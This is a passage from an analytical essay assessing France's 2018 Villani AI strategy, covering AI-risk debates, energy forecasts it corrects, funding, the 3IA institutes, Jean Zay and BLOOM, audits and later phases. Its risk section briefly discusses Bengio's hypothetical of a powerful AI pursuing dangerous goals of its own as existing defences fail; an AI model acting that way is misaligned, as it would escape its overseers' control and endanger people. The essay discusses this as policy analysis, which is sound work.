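All these proposals concern systems in use in 2018 or expected soon. Villani dismissed AI's "existential threats" to humanity in a single clause as purely speculative, with his reasons scattered through the report. Everyday algorithms were already influencing who got news, jobs and credit, as researchers such as Kate Crawford and Cathy O'Neil had pointed out. Many experts thought a weapon that could adapt to any situation as a person can was very unlikely and a long way off. Villani also distrusted the leading figures in AI who were promoting ideas of an all-powerful machine, and he thought Silicon Valley encouraged Europeans to believe that technology could develop in only one way.

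The harm that algorithms were already doing justified addressing it first, but did not justify leaving out the other risk. Villani has since made the general case for taking such risks seriously. In IRIS's *The central role of the scientist is that of a sentinel* (2026), he recalled that the physicist Enrico Fermi gave a uranium chain reaction only a 10% chance and refused to test it. Fermi's colleagues protested that 10% was enormous for something that might lead to an absolute weapon. Villani argued that the precautionary principle, which the French constitution limits to environmental damage, should apply to all serious issues. He was not discussing AI, but his argument also applies to AI risk unless its probability is negligible.

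In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning, asks readers to estimate the probability of each step towards a catastrophe. Very powerful AI has to become possible, someone has to give it a catastrophic task or set it up so that it pursues dangerous goals of its own, and existing defences have to fail. Probabilities of 50%, 20% and 10% would give a 1% risk, though these figures are only illustrative and nobody can measure the real ones. Still, anyone who calls the risk negligible has to say which step is so unlikely. Bengio assumes no relevant change in regulation, so a high estimate is an argument for regulating.

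Some leading experts had also become openly worried. Le Progrès Égyptien's *Intelligence artificielle : des experts sonnent l’alarme* reports the 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, who had both spoken at the launch of AI for Humanity. Company heads may have commercial reasons to describe their products as immensely powerful, but this applies less to another signatory, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google.

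Villani still does not share their view. In an interview with the magazine of the Caisse des Dépôts, a public financial institution, he mocked tech bosses who claim one day that AI will destroy humanity and the next that it will turn people into gods. His first concern was the domination of people by other people, and he called a loss of motivation, especially among the young, the most immediate risk. In Regards' *L'IA rend fou*, a debate published in July 2026, he added that a program wants nothing and remains a formula. This is a fair reply to anyone who imagines a resentful machine, but it does not answer Bengio, because a formula that operates a computer can do harm by pursuing a badly chosen goal without wanting anything. In the same debate, the mathematician Loucas Pillaud-Vivien described AI agents that already launch tasks, change files and control software.

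Villani has conceded more about what AI can do. *IA : les mathématiciens ont été « naïfs » regrette aujourd’hui Cedric Villani* (Dufeigneux, 2026) reports that in November 2026 he warned that AI could replace mathematicians and admitted that scientists had been somewhat naive. He was talking about research rather than extinction, but his admission makes it harder to assume that advanced AI is far off. His ranking of the dangers still has support. Numerama's *L'IA pourrait-elle vraiment provoquer la disparition de l'humanité ?* (2026) examines five scenarios and suggests that the most credible danger may be AI's effect on society, through unemployment, disinformation and division.

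The Villani report did not propose testing whether the most advanced systems were dangerous, although the auditors and explainability research it called for would have helped with such testing. This omission may have delayed France's work in the area. France formed INESIA, its national institute for AI evaluation and security, in early 2025, more than a year after Britain set up an equivalent.

### AI as a burden on the environment and a help to it

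According to Villani's ecology chapter, AI adds to the demand for electricity and rare metals, but it can also help manage energy better, monitor wildlife and improve weather forecasts. Better efficiency does not guarantee that the benefits will outweigh the harm, because of the **rebound effect**, in which people respond to a saving by consuming more. If each request to an AI system takes half as much energy but people make three times as many, total consumption rises by 50%. A household might also save money on heating and spend it on something else that uses energy. Villani therefore wanted AI to serve a more frugal economy as well as a more efficient one.

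Villani has since become more pessimistic. In the Caisse des Dépôts interview, he called AI's ecological impact disastrous and judged the harms much greater than the benefits. He included indirect effects, saying that AI serves polluting industries, encourages consumption and draws capital away from green investment.

### Testing the forecasts

The most alarming numbers in the chapter are not reliable. According to one set, from the French energy and climate think tank the Shift Project, digital technology's electricity use was growing by 8.5% a year, compared with 2% for the world's total. By 2030 it could reach 20% of world electricity use, or 50% in a pessimistic scenario, which the text equates with a tenfold rise in 20 years.

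Growth of 8.5% a year over 20 years is about a 5.1-fold increase. A tenfold increase would need about 12% a year. The shares do not follow from the growth rates either. At those rates, digital technology's share would grow about 2.5 times between 2015 and 2030, so it would have to have been 8% in 2015 to reach 20%, or 20% to reach 50%.

Researchers led by Jens Malmodin put the actual share at about 4% in 2020. The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres alone used 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, about 1.5% of world electricity, and expected their share to reach just under 3% in 2030. Adding networks and devices might bring the total to 6% or 7%.

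The other forecast was that computing would need more energy by 2040 than the whole world produces. Villani took it from a 2015 report in which the American semiconductor industry argued for research into more efficient chips. The report described what would happen without such chips, but Villani left out that condition. Data centres now use about 0.2% of the world's energy supply, so their consumption would have to grow more than 400-fold by 2040 for the forecast to come true.

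The concern behind the numbers was still reasonable. The agency expects data centres to use more than twice as much electricity in 2030 as in 2024, and the demand is spread very unevenly between places. In Ireland, data centres already use more than a fifth of the country's electricity.

### What followed

Villani wanted Ademe, the French environment and energy agency, to build a database of digital technology's impacts and a simple site where citizens could compare products. Parts of this exist. Ademe's Impact CO2 site estimates the emissions from habits such as streaming, and compar:IA, a culture ministry site opened in 2024, lets people compare two chatbots' answers and then estimates the energy used. In 2025 the French company Mistral, with Ademe's help, published an assessment showing that an answer of about a page from one of its models caused 1.14 grams of carbon dioxide emissions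 and used 45 millilitres of water. Few developers publish as much, so citizens still cannot compare the main products on equal terms.

Villani also proposed a state label for green cloud services, backed by tax incentives and public purchasing. EU law has relied more on obligations, requiring larger data centres to report their energy performance and those above one megawatt to reuse their waste heat where feasible.

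Villani gave examples of heat recovery, including a bank's data centre at Marne-la-Vallée that supplied water at 55 °C to a local heating system and a water sports centre. Another company recovered 60% of its servers' heat. He wrote that this cut the servers' energy consumption by more than half, which is wrong because the servers use as much electricity as before and the recovered heat replaces other fuel.

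The public supercomputer Jean Zay uses 19 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year and recovers 4 gigawatt-hours of heat, or about 21%. Since nearly all the electricity turns into heat, most of that heat is still wasted. A one-gigawatt data centre, the size of a campus that France was trying to attract in 2025, would use as much electricity in 19 hours as Jean Zay uses in a year.

For hardware, Villani put his hopes in neuromorphic chips, which imitate the brain and can use much less energy. They would suit embedded AI, which runs inside cars or machines rather than in a data centre. However, the Cour des comptes called France's results in embedded AI mixed.

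Villani wanted public data on weather, farming, energy, transport and biodiversity open to everyone, ideally before 2019. The national mapping agency made most of its data free in 2021, and Météo-France followed in January 2024, shortly before EU rules on high-value public data took effect. Villani imagined that the data could be used, among other things, to predict the weather without the differential equations used in conventional forecasting. The European weather centre has run an AI forecast of this kind since February 2025 and says it uses about 1,000 times less energy than the conventional one. The AI model was trained mainly on Europe's own weather archive, so French open data contributed little to it.

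France has gone furthest on frugal AI. In June 2024 the standards body AFNOR, working with the ecology ministry, published a reference guide with 31 good practices. The guide does not count a system as frugal just because it is efficient. Developers must first show that AI is needed and that a less demanding method would not do. This requirement addresses the rebound effect more directly than any of Villani's proposals, but the guide is voluntary, and a developer that wants to build the largest possible model can ignore it. The Cour des comptes judged France's progress on frugality significant but recommended a better response to AI's energy needs in the next phase.

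## Funding the plan and carrying it out

The French state planned to spend €1,527 million on AI for Humanity from 2018 to 2022, but it committed only about €1,272 million, 17% less. (The state commits funds when it formally allots them to a project, though it may pay them out years later.) The Cour des comptes reconstructed these figures for its 2025 evaluation:

| Area | Planned (€ million) | Committed (€ million) |
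|---|---|---|
| Research | 445 | 588 |
| Defence and security | 410 | 366 |
| Public services and data | 154 | 204 |
| Economy | 390 | 114 |
| Higher education, except doctorates | 128 | 0 |
| **Total** | **1,527** | **1,272** |

Support for the economy fell by 71%, while research received about a third more than planned. Most of the extra research money seems to have gone to joint projects with companies. The institutes that specialise in this work spent about €160 million on it, four times the forecast. Businesses lost less than the economy row suggests, because some of the help they received appears under research.

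In public services, the Health Data Hub and a call for projects from government departments each received about €80 million. The call supported 46 projects, including software that removes names from court judgments and software that detects fake online reviews. The Court of Auditors found the projects interesting but isolated, with little effect on how the administration works.

### Why the figures are approximate

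The government funded the strategy from ministries' existing budgets, two rounds of a national investment programme, and funds for innovation, skills and administrative reform, rather than creating a new fund. This let ministers announce measures and start them quickly. But the general funds also paid for many things besides AI, so someone had to decide which part of them belonged to the strategy. The departments in charge of the budget did not keep a complete record and had great difficulty giving the auditors consistent figures.

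Published totals therefore vary. The think-tank paper *Une IA à la française* (Institut Choiseul, 2024) puts first-phase spending at €1.8 billion, over €500 million more than the court could find.

Ezratty suspected in 2018 that the money would come from the €10 billion innovation fund, which was indeed one of the sources. A parliamentary record published by the Assemblée nationale describes the €1.5 billion as additional effort. Both descriptions can be accurate, because money that is new to AI may have come from another programme. The court could not establish a reliable figure for private money, so nobody can check the €500 million that some accounts of the launch mentioned.

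### The 3IA institutes

Villani wanted his network of institutes to offer researchers good pay, little administrative work and close contact with other disciplines, so that fewer would leave for private laboratories. An international jury chose four institutes in April 2019: Paris, with 48 research chairs, Côte d'Azur with 47, Grenoble with 31 and Toulouse with 24. Only about a dozen of the 150 chairs (8%) were international. The government signed the agreements in the summer of 2020, and the institutes were not fully under way until 2021, three years after Macron's speech.

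Inria estimates that over four years the network brought together more than 500 researchers, paid for nearly 500 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers, and trained more than 13,000 people a year. Inria coordinated this part of the strategy, so it was partly assessing its own work. Many of the researchers would have worked on AI in France anyway. The clearer gain is that universities, companies and laboratories in four cities began to plan AI research together, in a country that had not treated AI as a separate discipline.

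The jury turned down Paris-Saclay, one of the country's strongest scientific universities and the site of the Jean Zay supercomputer. According to the Cour des comptes, the jury gave more weight to the proposed projects than to the applicants' long-term strengths. The government wanted centres that would last, and this approach was better suited to awarding research grants. The slow start made the problem worse, because research plans from 2019 could be out of date by 2021. Paris-Saclay did receive money for individual chairs, and it joined the main network in the second phase.

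The institutes had funding for only four years, less than their German equivalents. In a 2023 question to the research minister, *Modèle économique 3IA Côte d'Azur*, Philippe Pradal asked about the future of the institute on the Riviera. The government provided bridging money, but short contracts made it harder to compete with companies for staff. The effort to attract researchers from abroad also fell short, and some of those involved blamed low salaries and a lack of help with settling in France.

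### Jean Zay and BLOOM

Villani asked for a supercomputer designed for AI and open to researchers and their industrial partners. The Jean Zay supercomputer largely met this request. It entered service in 2019 with a capacity of 16 petaflop/s, or 16 million billion calculations a second. Researchers who publish their results use it free of charge, and engineers help them adapt their programs. The European Commission later drew on this combination of machine and support staff for its "AI factories".

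The American supercomputer Summit had already reached 200 petaflop/s in 2019. Three extensions more than doubled the capacity of France's Jean Zay, bringing it to 37 petaflop/s by June 2022. France had still fallen further behind, because by then the United States had Frontier, which exceeded 1,000 petaflop/s. Demand for time on Jean Zay exceeded supply after every extension.

The best-known product of the Jean Zay supercomputer is BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network). More than 1,000 researchers worked on it in BigScience, an open project coordinated by the company Hugging Face, and trained it between March and July 2022. The Cour des comptes calls BLOOM a scientific success and rates its performance as similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-3. However, GPT-3 had come out two years earlier, so BLOOM did not bring France level with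 the leaders.

OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and no comparable French product followed from BLOOM. The court blames the lack of strong governance to follow up the project and bring together companies with enough money, but this is probably only part of the explanation. BLOOM was a research project whose first version continued whatever text it received, while OpenAI had spent years training its models to follow instructions. A French consortium would also have needed far more money. Microsoft had invested $1 billion (about €890 million) in OpenAI in 2019, nearly eight times what the French strategy committed to its whole economic strand.

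### Training, pay and diversity

Villani set three numerical targets for people, and France probably missed all of them.

Villani wanted to triple the number of people trained in AI within three years. No good count exists for 2018, so the exact change is unknown. But the government had planned €128 million for higher education below doctoral level and committed none of it. The 3IA institutes offered some courses, although teaching was not their priority. By 2023 the universities in today's network were training 39,200 people a year, and the government hopes to reach 101,600 by 2030. Even if it succeeds, the number will have grown 2.6-fold in seven years, much more slowly than Villani wanted.

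Doctoral training did better than schools. The state funded about 300 doctoral contracts, and another hundred theses were carried out in companies. In October 2021 the prime minister announced a €77 million research programme on digital technology and education, but the state later cancelled it after more than two years of preparation.

The second target was to double salaries at the start of a research career. A law of December 2020 guaranteed newly recruited researchers and lecturers at least twice the minimum wage, compared with about 1.4 times before. This rise of roughly 40% fell short of the target but applied to every discipline, so the government partly opened the "Pandora's box" Ezratty had described. Companies still pay AI specialists so much more that the Cour des comptes considers recruitment a serious problem for universities.

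Villani also wanted women to make up 40% of students on digital courses by 2020. The closest figures are for engineering schools, where women made up less than 30% of students that year and a smaller share in computing. The strategy contained no large programme on the subject, so it had little effect on this result. None of the four indicators the government adopted for the strategy in 2024 measures the share of women.

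### The laboratory on work

Villani did not think anyone could forecast changes in jobs well enough to design a single national programme in advance, so he wanted the public laboratory he proposed to carry out both studies and experiments.

The closest thing to Villani's idea is LaborIA, which the labour ministry and Inria set up in 2021. It studies how tasks, skills and relations between staff and management change when an organisation introduces AI. This covers the first half of his idea, but LaborIA does not run the large-scale trials of training and support he had in mind. The AI strategy did not fund LaborIA. The Cour des comptes warned that France could fall behind, with harmful effects, if it neglected the sectors AI would change most.

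### Who was in charge

More than twenty bodies were directly involved in running the first phase, and their roles were not always clear. Inria coordinated research, the interministerial digital directorate handled public services, and the economy ministry dealt with industry. Two agencies ran most of the funding competitions. The armed forces ministry managed the defence strand on its own, so more than a quarter of the committed funds were outside any real joint management.

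A national coordinator was supposed to coordinate the plan, with a staff of mainly one deputy. The first coordinator worked in a service of the prime minister and left in November 2019. Coordination then stopped until March 2020, when the government moved it to the economy ministry to help spread AI through the economy. The economic strand still lost most of its money. A coordinator inside one ministry also has less authority over the others than one who answers to the prime minister.

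The two "grand challenges" depended just as heavily on individuals and lost momentum when their coordinators left. Their records of spending and results also became patchy. Across the strategy, officials gradually stopped collecting indicators of progress and did not replace them with new ones. Ministers therefore had little evidence about which programmes worked when they announced a second phase in November 2021, and they did not order a general evaluation first.

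### Two audits and the government's account

The Cour des comptes first evaluated the strategy in April 2023. SCAI's *Report of the Cour des Comptes on the national research strategy* (2023) notes that this audit covered research and higher education, the parts with the most funding. The court concluded that prioritizing research had kept France from falling behind, but that funding was too short-term and management had weakened. By 2025 the government had carried out four of the court's seven recommendations and parts of two others. It had not acted on the remaining one, which was to forecast how many AI-trained teachers and researchers the country would need.

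The 2025 audit covered the whole strategy and compared it with Villani's proposals. It found that about a third of his recommendations had largely not been carried out, while the state had mostly put the rest into practice. This measure is rough because it gives a small administrative change the same weight as a national training programme, and it does not show whether the recommendations worked. The court also relied partly on information from the national coordinator, who had an interest in a good result.

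The government has been more positive. When it launched the second phase, the Ministère de l'Économie (2021) credited the first with institutes, chairs, doctorates and computing capacity, all in research. *Faire de la France une puissance de l'IA* (Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle, 2025), a later press document, stated that the strategy had made France a "champion" of AI, with more than €2.5 billion invested since 2018. That figure is close to the €2.582 billion planned for the first two phases, but the state had committed about €2.1 billion by June 2025.

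The court agrees with parts of this account. France has more than 4,000 AI researchers, the third-highest number in the world, and ranks first in Europe for generative AI in several comparisons. It also rose from 13th to 5th in the Global AI Index between September 2024 and September 2025. But that jump is weak evidence that a policy begun in 2018 worked, because research institutes do not produce results that suddenly.

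### Did the strategy produce France's AI companies?

By 2025 France had over 1,000 AI start-ups, twice as many as in 2021, and they had raised nearly €2 billion in 2024. But investors worldwide invested heavily in AI after ChatGPT was released, so the number of start-ups would probably have grown without a national strategy.

The first phase created few companies directly. The 3IA institutes proposed six start-ups, of which three were founded. Inria's start-up programme, which the strategy did not fund, helped create more than 60 between 2020 and 2024.

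Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix founded Mistral, the best-known French AI company, in Paris in 2023. Mensch came from DeepMind, and Lample and Lacroix came from Meta. Meta, then called Facebook, had opened its Paris laboratory in 2015, and Mensch had finished his doctorate at Inria in 2018, before any of the new institutes existed. The company therefore owes more to France's older strength in mathematics and to the foreign laboratories than to the programmes of the first phase. Villani was right in this case to welcome these laboratories, because although they took researchers away from public institutions, some of those researchers went on to start a French competitor.

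The state later helped AI start-ups. Its investment bank, Bpifrance, took part in Mistral's first funding round, and the national coordinator met many founders before they had created their companies or decided to base them in France. The Cour des comptes reports that many people in the field regard this network of researchers, founders and investors as one of the strategy's main benefits, though it developed mostly after 2022. The strategy was not designed with generative AI in mind, and officials and scientists did not make the technology a priority when they designed a new national AI research programme from late 2021.

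### What the later phases kept and dropped

The second phase was meant to correct the neglect of the economy. The government announced €1.5 billion of state money for it but ended up planning €1.055 billion. Research and higher education again received the largest share, 65% of the total. Only one programme, IA Booster, directly helped companies to adopt AI, and its budget was cut from €25 million to €10 million, about 1% of the total. The government had decided that investing in French AI suppliers would do more for the economy than advising their customers one by one.

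Some of Villani's research ideas did better in this phase. Nine "AI clusters", including Paris-Saclay, replaced the four institutes, and private partners contributed more than expected. Training finally received money, with €200 million set aside for new courses. Jean Zay grew to 126 petaflop/s, although demand is still more than five times its capacity. France planned to have a much larger public machine, Alice Recoque, by the end of 2026.

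The delays continued. The state first committed money to the clusters in November 2024, three years after announcing them. By then it had cut their budget from €450 million to €360 million and their duration from seven years to five. By June 2025 it had paid out €289 million for the whole second phase, about a third of what it had committed.

Macron's government launched a third phase of the strategy in February 2025 and added a plan for businesses in July. *Osez l'IA* describes this plan as the last building block of the 2018 strategy. The plan aims to train 15 million working people by 2030 and to have every large company, and 80% of small and medium-sized ones, using AI by then. Pionniers de l'IA, a €100 million programme for high-risk projects in strategic sectors, recalls Villani's wish for a French DARPA.

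These goals are closer to Villani's broad conception of AI policy than anything in the first two phases, but the Cour des comptes found that the state funding announced for them was far below earlier levels. Most of the €109 billion that the government publicised in February 2025 is private investment in data centres. In *Stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle*, a written question to the minister for AI, Antoine Valentin contrasted such announcements with the court's findings. The court called for the creation, by the end of 2025, of a general secretariat for AI under the prime minister, with adequate staff and authority over the other bodies.

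Public services dropped out of the strategy in 2023, when their funding stopped. Ministries were supposed to present plans for using AI in June 2025, but the government held the plans back because they had too little substance. In April 2026, three state inspectorates compared how administrations were introducing AI and examined what they needed to succeed (Letier, Mercier and colleagues, 2026, *Le déploiement de l'intelligence artificielle dans les administrations publiques*). The digital directorate had already estimated that giving all public employees basic generative AI tools and extending the ministries' most mature projects would cost about €100 million a year from 2026. The government had not budgeted for this when the court published its report.
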